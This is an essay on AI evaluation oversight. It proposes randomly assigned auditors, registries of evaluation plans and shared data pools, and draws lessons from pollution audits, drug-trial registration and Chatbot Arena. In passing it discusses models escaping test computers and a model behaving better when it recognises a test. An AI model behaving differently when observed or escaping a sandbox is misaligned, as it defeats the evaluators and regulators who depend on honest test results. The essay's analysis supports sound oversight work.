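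At first the accord had no dates. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" and announce a plan for their technical controls by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor hired in December could wait a month to learn what it should check.

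The accord also does not define who is qualified to do the work, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap and gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then assesses them. Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

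These critics sell audits themselves. Schellman, which Desai runs, offers accredited AI assurance, and stricter rules on qualifications could bring it customers and keep out cheaper competitors. Their complaint is still sound, because anyone can read the two pages and see what is missing. Undercutting is also a real danger, since plants in Gujarat could buy reports for less than an honest audit cost.

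The same omission appeared earlier, in the voluntary commitments by seven AI companies that the Biden administration announced. Some of these commitments involved outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat experiment | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The AI company |
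| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Not specified, but the company does the hiring |
| Who may audit | Auditors the regulator has certified | Auditors the regulator has certified | Not defined |
| Who repeats the tests | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, for 20 per cent of readings | Nobody specified |
| When the report is due | 15 February each year | 15 February each year | No date |

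The accord most resembles Gujarat's old system but has fewer safeguards. AI evaluators may be less dishonest than Gujarat's auditors were, since some have published harsh findings and they have fewer competitors ready to replace them. But if dozens of firms start to compete for this work, evaluators will face more pressure to be lenient.

Eleven days before the accord, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published stricter terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control. AI companies would not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. Each company would also admit several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagreed.

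The letter's conditions on independence would deal with Desai's example, but they would still let a company choose its evaluator and pay it a fixed fee. The evaluator could then hope, as Gujarat's auditors did, that a lenient report would bring another contract. Letting in several evaluators helps, because a company would find it harder to keep all of them lenient.

### What the law requires

Some governments have gone further than the accord. Illinois imposes the clearest duty through SB 315, which requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. The law also sets rules for auditors' access, record-keeping and the publication of results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and offered wording for this one.

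California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers how it uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before it releases a new model, it must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can say so and still comply. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach and does not require developers to hire an auditor either.

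California has since begun to regulate the auditors themselves. Under SB 813, a state agency will bring together working groups to write standards for them. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from selling or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study a licensing system. These measures address who qualifies as an auditor, which the accord does not specify, though the standards do not exist yet.

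The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is a recognized way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose large-scale risks. A developer is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. The second exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce. But the developer runs the search, and it has little reason to offer attractive terms if a failed search lets it go ahead without an outside evaluation.

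A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add national rules. Germer (2026) welcomes the bill in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* but argues that oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen and truly independent people verify them. The Ketek trial supports the point about records, because investigators proved the fraud with documents the doctor's office had made at the time.

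The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four "AI assurance levels" to describe how thorough an audit was. At the lowest level, auditors have limited time and access and must take much of what the company tells them on trust. The highest is meant to be strong enough for agreements between countries that do not trust each other. The scale would stop a company from presenting a quick review as a deep one. AVERI wants to improve auditing generally and does not plan to sell audits, so it has less to gain from its advice than Schellman does.

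Under the accord and the Code of Practice, the company still finds its own assessor, and Illinois requires the developer to arrange an audit. A register like California's would keep out unqualified auditors, but Gujarat's regulator had also certified all the auditors there.

### A central pool for AI evaluations

A law could apply the Gujarat design to AI. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the law covers six companies and requires two assessments of each company a year, at $2 million per assessment.

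The 12 assessments would cost $24 million. Repeating a fifth of the tests might cost another $400,000 per assessment, or $4.8 million, and running the system $1.2 million. The total would be $30 million, an average of $5 million per company. That average is about 0.05 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The government could collect the money through a levy in proportion to each company's spending on computing, so that smaller developers pay less. It should fix the levy for several years, because companies that could cut it after a bad report would have much the same influence over evaluators as companies that pay them directly.

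A public body would keep a roster of evaluators that had proved their skills and declared their interests. Before choosing one for a company, it would exclude any that had sold the company training environments, helped design its safeguards or held its shares. It would then choose at random from the remaining evaluators with the right expertise. The company could object to a specific conflict of interest, but it could not turn down an evaluator for being strict.

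An evaluator that takes no company money, like METR, can still lose its access after a harsh report. An assigned evaluator could write such a report without risking its fees or access if the company could not dismiss it and the law guaranteed its access.

Another organisation, perhaps a government laboratory, would repeat a random 20 per cent of the tests on a saved copy of the same model. If an evaluator invented the results of *k* tests, the chance that the checkers would repeat at least one of them is about

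1 − 0.8^*k*.

The chance of catching an evaluator is 20 per cent if it invents one result, 67 per cent if it invents five and 89 per cent if it invents ten. An evaluator that skipped most of its testing, as many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have done, would very probably be caught.

The checkers would have to allow for chance. Suppose a model escapes from a test computer in a proportion *p* of attempts, and the evaluator and the checkers each make *n* attempts. The typical difference between two honest results is

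√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the true escape rate is 10 per cent and each side makes 200 attempts, their results will typically differ by 3 percentage points by chance. A gap between 10 per cent from the evaluator and 12 from the checkers is therefore no cause for worry, but if the checkers find 25 per cent, somebody should read the records of both sets of attempts.

Pay should depend on accuracy only for tests with a settled procedure. Part of an evaluator's job is to judge whether a company has argued convincingly that its model is safe, and two competent evaluators may honestly disagree. A bonus for agreement would teach them to guess each other's answers. It would also discourage the public disagreement that the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want.

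### Objections to assigned evaluators

There may be too few evaluators to fill a roster. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) presents the Illinois law as requiring an audit from a profession that does not exist. If only two organisations can competently test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, a draw between them is barely random. But taking the choice away from the company matters more than making it random, and a public body could assign evaluators by hand while the roster was short. A dependable fee would probably attract more evaluators. In Gujarat, auditors offered to do more audits than the experiment had available, though the state already had trained auditors, which AI lacks.

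Assigning evaluators would also spread secrets. An evaluator needs to see unreleased models and details of a company's security, and some tests involve classified knowledge about weapons. If a new organisation arrived every year, many more people would learn this information, and some could later work for a competitor. The public body could reduce the risk by arranging security clearances in advance for everyone on the roster and assigning each evaluator for three years. It could also let a company keep its most sensitive material on its own premises.

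A three-year term would also help evaluators build specialist knowledge. They need time to understand how a company trains and monitors its models, and METR's staff at Anthropic will presumably do better work in their second year than in their first month. Gujarat's old system had the same three-year maximum. A longer term would save more effort, but it would give the evaluator's staff more time to make friends at the company or start hoping for jobs there.

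The comparison with pollution is weakest on measurement. Two engineers with the same equipment can expect similar results when they measure the particles from a chimney, and the law sets a limit on those particles. AI has few such limits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are notoriously difficult to build, and finds little agreement on the main risks.

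Repeating a test can show that an evaluator ran it and reported the result honestly, but not that the test was any good. SWE-bench Verified had tests that rejected correct answers, and they would have rejected the same answers however many people ran them. So a public body should spend part of its budget on a second evaluator who designs a different test of the same danger without seeing the first one. If the results disagree, at least one of the tests is probably measuring something else. This costs more than repeating a test and gives a less tidy answer, but it addresses test quality, which is the larger problem in AI.

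Plants in Gujarat also knew in advance when the auditor was coming, so they could run their cleaning equipment just for that day. AI assessments have the same weakness. A company could turn on extra monitoring for the weeks of an assessment, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Unannounced checks of the company's ordinary records would deal with the first problem but help less with the second, because current methods can't reliably tell whether a model behaves well only when it is observed.

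The body that assigns evaluators also needs oversight. A government that wants its country's companies to win the AI race could fill the roster with lenient evaluators, and one with a grudge against a company could send it the harshest. Trump, who opposes new AI rules, told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, so an agency under the president's control might not be much stricter than the companies. A body with its own budget, a published roster and a random draw that outsiders can verify would be harder to misuse.

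Better reports would also need to have consequences. Gujarat's plants probably polluted less because they expected the regulator to believe the new audits and punish the worst offenders. No one can penalize an AI company under the accord, so an honest, unfavourable report would go to a committee of the company's own board, which could choose not to act on it. If the report were published, the board would face some pressure, including from customers and insurers who read it. Illinois has rules on publishing its audits, so it offers a better test than the accord of whether such pressure is enough.

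## Trial registration, and what a registry of AI evaluations would record

An honest evaluation does the public little good if the company can choose which results to publish. Drug research has long had this problem, known as publication bias. Studies with favourable results are published more often than others, so the published results look better than the full set.

Published studies alone can't show how large the bias is, so Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's files in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. A drug maker must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. It must state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, then report the results obtained that way. The researchers took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients, and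 searched for a published paper on each trial.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read all the papers would have thought 48 of 51 trials (94 per cent) were positive, but the FDA had judged only 38 of 74 (51 per cent) positive. In the trials behind the 11 papers that contradicted the FDA, the drug had failed on the main measure chosen in advance. Nine of these papers left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a better one.

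The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. The effect size is the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about 32 per cent higher. The drugs did beat placebo in the full record, but by less than doctors had reason to believe from the journals.

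Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them.

### How trial registration works

The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its researchers had registered it. The rule took effect in 2005 and, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, required registration before the first participant enrolled. An entry gives the trial's purpose, design, eligibility rules, and main and secondary measures, so readers can compare the published paper with the plan.

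The journals' rule doesn't bind a company that doesn't want to publish. A 2007 US law requires the person or organisation responsible for a trial, usually the sponsor, to register it and later enter a summary of the results, whether or not a journal publishes them. The summary is normally due within 12 months after researchers collect the last data for the main measure.

*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the site listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, most of them outside the law's requirements. Exempt studies include the earliest trials of new drugs in people, studies of behavioural treatments, and studies in which researchers only observe patients. The FDA could not fine offenders until it had issued detailed regulations, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*.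 Those regulations did not take effect until January 2017.

### What registration achieved

In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47 per cent) were published in a form that agreed with the FDA's judgment, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs on the same measure. Effect sizes were inflated by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs, and the inflation almost disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

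Their list of 30 trials gives a registry number for 22. All 22 were published in some form, although two appeared only in a combined paper that made them look positive. Of the eight trials without a number, six were never published. Five of those six tested the drug vilazodone, and one review called their results "astonishingly unfavorable". Registration may not be why the 22 were published, since the trials without numbers may have come from earlier years, when companies hid more results.

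Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a larger change. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with two of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

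Investigators' freedom to choose the main measure afterwards could explain much of this. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main one. If investigators could have presented that as the main result, about half of these trials might have looked positive, close to the share before 2000.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused the change, because other things changed too. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running trials. Tougher comparators are an unlikely explanation, because Kaplan and Irvin found that trials used placebos about as often in both periods. They acknowledge that their design can't show cause.

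The timing also casts doubt on how much registration changed. According to the start dates in their tables, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when the registry opened, so their investigators must have registered partway through. Registering then could still have stopped them from switching measures after seeing the results, but it can't have shaped their original plans. Registration probably reduced selective reporting, but nobody knows how much of the fall from 57 to 8 per cent it explains.

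### Late and missing results

Many researchers still register trials late or never enter the results in a registry. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials with main completion dates between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64 per cent of them in advance and put summary results in a registry for 46 per cent. Results from 69 per cent appeared in a journal, and results from 81 per cent appeared somewhere within five years.

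*Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found a worse record. In October 2020, about nine in ten of the universities' trials with summary results due on the US registry had not reported them, a total of 1,468 trials. Results that were reported came an average of 981 days after the trial ended. Only four of the 1,468 trials appeared to break US law. That count was probably too low, because the tracking tool did not yet reflect a February 2020 court ruling that the law also covered trials from 2007 to 2017, but most of the missing results still seem to have been legal.

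The government rarely enforced the law even where it applied. Turner and colleagues report that by about 2021, sponsors had accumulated more than $5 billion in uncollected potential fines. Many journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule were still publishing trials that researchers had registered late or not at all.

A registry entry also can't stop authors from describing their results more favourably than they deserve. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* describes five antidepressant trials whose papers reported the unfavourable main result but concluded in the summary that the treatment worked.

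### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI companies can also choose among results. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), uses the votes to score each model and publishes a ranking. It also lets companies test unreleased models under code names.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much private testing took place. From January to March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 of the site's comparisons, asking the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4 and ten from Google, but none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes models that compete on the site.

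A company that tests 27 variants can publish the one that voters liked best and never mention the others. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they did not show that Meta had picked its top scorer. But the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that its public Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

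To see how much luck could affect a model's score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Private testing also gives a company data, because the company sees the prompts users send to its models. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on Arena data raised a small model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a test built from Arena prompts, but did not improve its score on a general knowledge test.

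### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a company tests *N* variants that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ by chance, and the best will on average be too high by

inflation = *m* × *σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the chance error in one score and *m* is the average height, in standard deviations, of the largest of *N* random draws from a normal distribution. For a model that is about as good as its opponents, Singh and colleagues derive

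*σ* ≈ 347/√*v*,

where *v* is the number of votes. After 3,000 votes, *σ* is about 6.3 points, and after 1,000 it is about 11.

| Variants tested (*N*) | *m* | Inflation after 1,000 votes each | Inflation after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

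A lead of 13 points is small. It means voters would prefer the model about 52 times in 100. But it can move a model up a few places in the ranking when several models have similar scores.

Real variants differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 27 variants and 3,000 votes each, the standard deviation of the measured scores is √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21, so the top-scoring variant should score about 42 points above the average. Roughly 38 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and the other 4 are luck.

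In a safety test the company usually prefers a low score, and the same calculation works in reverse. Suppose a model escapes from a test computer in 10 per cent of attempts, and the company runs ten separate tests of 200 attempts each. The standard error of each result is 2.1 percentage points. If the company publishes only the lowest result, that result will on average be 10 − 1.54 × 2.1, or about 6.7 per cent. The published result would be true, but it would understate the model's escape rate by about a third.

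### Arena's reply and later rules

Arena disputed much of the criticism. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025. It also pointed out, correctly, that the scores of the two identical models had overlapping margins of error. A gap of 17 points is unremarkable with so few votes. But this does not answer the complaint, because a company allowed to publish only the higher score would still gain four places.

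The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues mention a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains most of the gap. The simulation included real differences between variants, while Arena counted only luck. Arena thinks helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

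Arena is right that this isn't cheating if the company releases the model that voters liked. But that model is the one of 27 variants that pleased Arena's voters most, and it may not be the best at anything else. A rival that tested only one variant had no others to choose from.

Arena has since improved its rules. *Arena's Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy as of October 2026, makes the score of any privately tested model preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. These votes remove the luck from the score because the company did not use them to choose the variant. Once a public model's test begins, nobody can stop it. *Arena's Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the April 2026 version, already required companies that release a model early on the site to confirm in writing that they will release the same model elsewhere. *Arena's Leaderboard Changelog*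 records changes to the scoring.

Under Arena's October 2026 policy, companies may still test several variants privately, receive the scores in confidence and withdraw a model partway through. The public doesn't learn how many they tried. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time, but the policy does neither.

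Arena now also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. *The Next Web's Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million eight months after it launched the service. Arena promised "no preferential treatment" when it announced the service in *LMArena's New Product*. It may well keep that promise, but readers of the ranking should be able to see which companies are its customers.

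### A sample registry entry

A registry of AI evaluations would show what a company planned to measure, how many tests it ran and what it left out. METR's disclosures and California's reporting rules already make some of this public, but neither gives readers a plan to compare with the results.

The following entry is invented. It describes an outside evaluator, B, testing whether a model made by company A escapes from a test computer.

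| Field | Entry | When B files it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Saved copy of 3 March, code name "Heron"; one of six variants under test, each with its own entry | Before testing |
| Funder | A pays B a fixed fee of $400,000, which is 9 per cent of B's yearly income; A also supplies free use of the model | Before testing |
| Contract terms | A has 14 days to ask for the removal of trade secrets but can't block publication; B may warn the regulator at any time | Before testing |
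| Environment version | Escape tests, version 2.3, with 40 tasks; grader version 1.7; sealed copy held by the registry | Before testing |
| Planned measures | Main: share of attempts in which the model runs a command outside the test computer. Secondary: share in which it tries to | Before testing |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers spend ten days improving the prompts and tools; up to two million tokens per attempt; safeguards off | Before testing, with changes noted afterwards |
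| Stopping rule | Five attempts at each task, 200 in all; B repeats an attempt only after a technical failure and lists every repeat | Before testing |
| Result | Escaped in 24 attempts (12 per cent) and tried to in 61 (30.5 per cent); nine repeats | After testing |
| Withheld parts | Task wording and two escape methods, because they could help an attacker; A removed one paragraph about its network | After testing |

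Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give. It needs its own field because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. It also affects comparisons between scores. If the two FrontierMath scores of OpenAI's o3 had had entries like this, readers could have checked how much of the gap came from extra computing power, and they would have seen OpenAI listed as the funder from the start.

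A stopping rule set in advance prevents an evaluator from ending the test just after a run of good results. The number of variants in the first row matters because, as on Arena, readers can't allow for a choice they don't know about.

Registries are more useful if computers can read them. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) proposed a global "trial bank" that would hold the details of drug trials as structured data, not only prose. Structured entries should be easier to produce for AI evaluations, because the software that runs an evaluation already records most of what the entry needs. If somebody found a fault in version 1.7 of a grader, researchers could then search for every test that used it. Suppliers could list faulty training environments in the same way, to help customers find out which models had trained on them.

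### Short release cycles and secret tests

AI companies release models much faster than drug companies release drugs. On 14 November 2024 a Google model took first place on Chatbot Arena. An OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a newer Google model took the lead a day later. If AI companies had 12 months to file results, as drug sponsors do, most entries would describe models that few people still used.

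A better deadline would be the day the company releases the model, the day it publicly cites the result, or 30 days after testing ends, whichever comes first. Registering the plan need not cause much delay. An evaluator that runs the same tests on every model could register one standing plan and add only the model version, the date and any changes.

Some of the most useful work starts without a plan, when researchers notice strange behaviour and follow it up. A registry should accept such work at any time and label it exploratory. Readers would then know to treat the figures with more caution, and researchers wouldn't have to withhold a warning because they hadn't registered a plan.

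Evaluators can keep their tests secret and still prove that they did not change them after seeing the results. Before testing begins, the evaluator computes a hash of the test files, which is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the files. It publishes the hash and keeps the files. An inspector can later recompute the hash from the files and compare it with the published one.

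A hash doesn't show whether the test was any good. To judge that, someone outside the company would have to open the sealed copy and check the test, as engineers checked the public tests in SWE-bench Verified. The registry would also need to keep its sealed copies secure, because a collection of every evaluator's private tests would be valuable to any developer that wanted to train on them.

Companies will want to hide unreleased models too. A code name is enough until release, when the registry would add the real name. If the company abandons the model, it could keep the name secret, but the result should still appear. Otherwise the missing results would tend to come from models that had done badly.

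### How companies could game a registry

The simplest method is to rehearse. A company could run a test privately and register a second run only if it liked the first score. This does limited harm for an ordinary benchmark, because the second run, much like Arena's new votes, is a new measurement that doesn't carry over the luck of the first. It does much more harm for a safety test, because a company that saw an alarming result in rehearsal would not register the test.

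The choice of safety tests therefore can't be left to the company. The FDA's files were a reliable record of antidepressant trials because companies needed approval and had to submit their plans before they knew the results. A law on AI could similarly name the dangers that a developer must test for before release, and require a registry entry for each. It could also require the developer to list any other tests it had run for those dangers on the same model or its variants. The developer would not have to list the thousands of small tests that engineers run every week for other purposes.

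A company could also write a vague plan, such as "performance on cybersecurity tasks", which would let it report the most flattering of a dozen measures, as happened in the 11 misleading antidepressant papers. The registry should reject any entry that doesn't specify one main measure and how the evaluator will calculate it. Software could then compare the planned measure with the reported one and mark any difference on the entry.

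Low effort is harder to police. A company might honestly register two days of elicitation and report that its model could not do anything dangerous. Other evaluators could at least see the entry and say that two days was too little. A regulator could set a minimum, but would have to revise it often as methods improved.

### Enforcement

The record of drug registries suggests that large fines achieve little if nobody collects them, and that a law's coverage matters as much as its penalties. The British universities could leave over a thousand trials unreported with little risk of breaking US law. A registry of AI evaluations that covered only finished products, or only tests by outside evaluators, would leave similar gaps.

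The journals' rule worked faster. Registrations rose by 73 per cent in the five months around its start in 2005, according to Turner and colleagues. Researchers wanted to publish, and the editors controlled publication. AI companies usually announce results on their own websites, so journals have little influence over them, but they want high leaderboard rankings and contracts with governments and large firms. Arena could refuse to rank a model until the company disclosed how many variants it had tested. A government department could decline to consider any safety result that had no registry entry.

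Turner and colleagues favour an even earlier check, the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and makes a provisional decision on publication before the study begins. More than 300 journals offered this by 2021, though few of the major medical ones did. An outside evaluator and a company could similarly settle the plan and the publication terms together, so that the company would have to accept or refuse publication before it knew whether the result would embarrass it.

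A regulator would still need a way to find tests that a company never registered. Each scored attempt leaves a record on the company's computers, so an inspector could pick a few weeks at random and compare those records with the registry's entries. Late results would need little work from the regulator, because the registry could publish a list of overdue entries naming the company responsible for each.

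## Sharing data among competitors: drug company pools and AI environments

The public can use a registry to see which evaluations took place and their results. A registry is less useful to an engineer about to train a model with a kind of grader that a competitor already knows is faulty. AI companies treat their environments as trade secrets, much as drug companies treat their records of what chemical compounds do. But drug companies have found ways to learn from each other's records. In MELLODDY, which ran from June 2019 to May 2022, ten drug companies trained shared models without showing one another their data. In other projects, companies pooled some of the data itself.

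### How MELLODDY kept the data in place

Early in the search for a drug, chemists run assays, which are laboratory tests of what a compound does, such as whether it blocks a certain protein. A model trained on the results can predict how an untested compound will behave. *MELLODDY* (2022), the project's main scientific paper, reports that the ten companies together had more than 2.6 billion results, covering over 21 million compounds and 40,000 assays. Patents did not yet protect most of this work, so a company that revealed its compounds would have shown its rivals which drugs it was working on.

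MELLODDY used federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stay with their owners. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. Each company kept its data in its own account on Amazon's cloud service. Before uploading the data, staff removed the assay names and replaced each compound's structure with a "fingerprint", a string of numbers that records its chemical features.

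All the companies' models shared a trunk, which turned a compound's fingerprint into a general description of the compound. Each company also had a private head, which turned that description into predictions for its own assays. In each round of training, a company ran a batch of its data through the model and calculated how the trunk's weights should change to reduce the errors. It sent these changes to a central server, which added them to those from the other companies, ten in all, and returned the total. Every company then made the same update to its copy of the trunk and adjusted its own head in private.

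Even these changes can give away secrets. With one company's changes in hand, an attacker could tell whether that company had used a particular compound, and would be right more than 90 per cent of the time. Each pair of companies therefore agreed on random numbers that one of them added to its changes and the other subtracted. If *a* and *b* are the true changes from two companies and *r* is their random number, the server receives *a* + *r* and *b* − *r*, and

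(*a* + *r*) + (*b* − *r*) = *a* + *b*.

The server computes the correct total without learning either part. The companies also added a mask that only they could remove, so the server could not read the total either.

A company could still work out from the total that someone had used a certain compound, but not who. That protection fails if one company leaves, because the change in the total can be traced to that company. To prevent this, Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a legal rule that companies may join or leave only in groups.

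The MELLODDY project had a budget of about €18.4 million, of which the drug companies contributed €10 million, according to World Pharma Today. Opendata, web and dolomites' *Project "MELLODDY" data sheet* lists the European Union's maximum contribution as €8 million. Computing in the final year cost only $1.19 million. Secrecy slowed the work, since nobody could enter another company's systems to fix a problem, and one company's mistake could force all the others to repeat their work.

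### What the companies gained

All ten companies got better models. The shared models were typically 4 per cent better at sorting active compounds from inactive ones and 2 per cent better at estimating how active a compound was. They could also make confident predictions about a range of compounds about 10 per cent wider.

These percentages are easy to misread, because they measure how much of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one the shared model closed:

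improvement = (shared score − own score) / (1 − own score).

The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the companies' own models already scored between 0.6 and 0.8 at sorting compounds, where 1 is perfect. A company that started at 0.7 and closed 4 per cent of the gap to a perfect score would reach 0.712. The review calls the improvements modest, which seems fair.

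A small gain can still be useful when a company is choosing among many compounds. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a former student or colleague of the project's leader, puts the typical increase in confident predictions at 5.5 per cent, or 55,000 more in a set of a million compounds. Most of these predictions were that a compound would do nothing, but even such a prediction can spare chemists from making the compound.

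The gains were much larger for safety tests and for pharmacokinetics, which is how the body absorbs and removes a drug. This is probably because companies pursue different diseases but all need to know whether a compound is toxic to patients. If so, pooling helps most with problems that every company has. Faulty graders are such a problem in AI, since two companies may train their models for different work and still have tests that fail in the same way.

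The benefits were also uneven, with companies that contributed little data gaining more. Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, told Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." This is unsurprising, because a company with little data of its own has more to learn from the others, but it gives the largest companies a reason not to join.

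Secrecy made this hard to correct. The companies could read only the combined changes, and the server could not read even those, so nobody could easily measure what each company had added and pay it accordingly. The standard measure, the Shapley value, is the average improvement a member brings when it joins each possible group of the others. Ten companies can form 1,023 groups, and a full calculation would require training a model for each. MELLODDY carried out only 219 sets of training and testing runs in its final year.

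### Later drug projects

By the end of the project, the partners planned to offer MELLODDY's technology to other drug companies for a fee, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an EU record of the project. Several newer projects have tried other arrangements. Eli Lilly lets companies use its prediction models through a service called TuneLab if they let Lilly train the models on their data. Lilly interviews applicants to judge the quality of their science. More than 600 companies applied, and Lilly had accepted about 50 by April 2026, Amsen reports. This selection keeps out companies with little to offer, but it also lets one competitor decide who may join.

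A network of nine drug companies, organized by the software firm Apheris, has reported much larger gains than MELLODDY did. Five of its members trained OpenFold3, a public model that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules attached to them, on 20,167 private structures. Apheris reports that the share of drug-like molecules the model placed correctly rose from 28.9 to 46.8 per cent on 1,056 structures held back for testing. Each company could have achieved some of that rise by training on its own structures, but the shared model also beat every version trained on a single company's data, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris sells the technology, so it has an interest in these results.

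It is less clear who outside the network will benefit. Amsen reported in April 2026 that the companies' training would improve the public tool for everyone, but Apheris now says that a model's weights belong to the members who helped train it. A pool can therefore share a model among its members while excluding everyone else, including users of the public model that the pool started from.

Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, has suggested that companies might do better to produce new data together and publish them. Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium lead a project of this kind, Ligand-AI, which measures how proteins interact with billions of small molecules. Publishing new data reveals nothing about a company's past research. AI companies could pay for new environments together without releasing their old ones.

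### Pools that share the data themselves

TransCelerate, a non-profit group of drug companies, runs a pool in which members can see and download one another's data from the control arms of past trials, meaning the patients who received a placebo or the standard treatment. In 2019 the pool had data from nearly 140 trials and more than 85,000 patients, and 16 of the 20 member companies were contributing, according to Clinical Research News' *Control Arm Supplementation* (2019).

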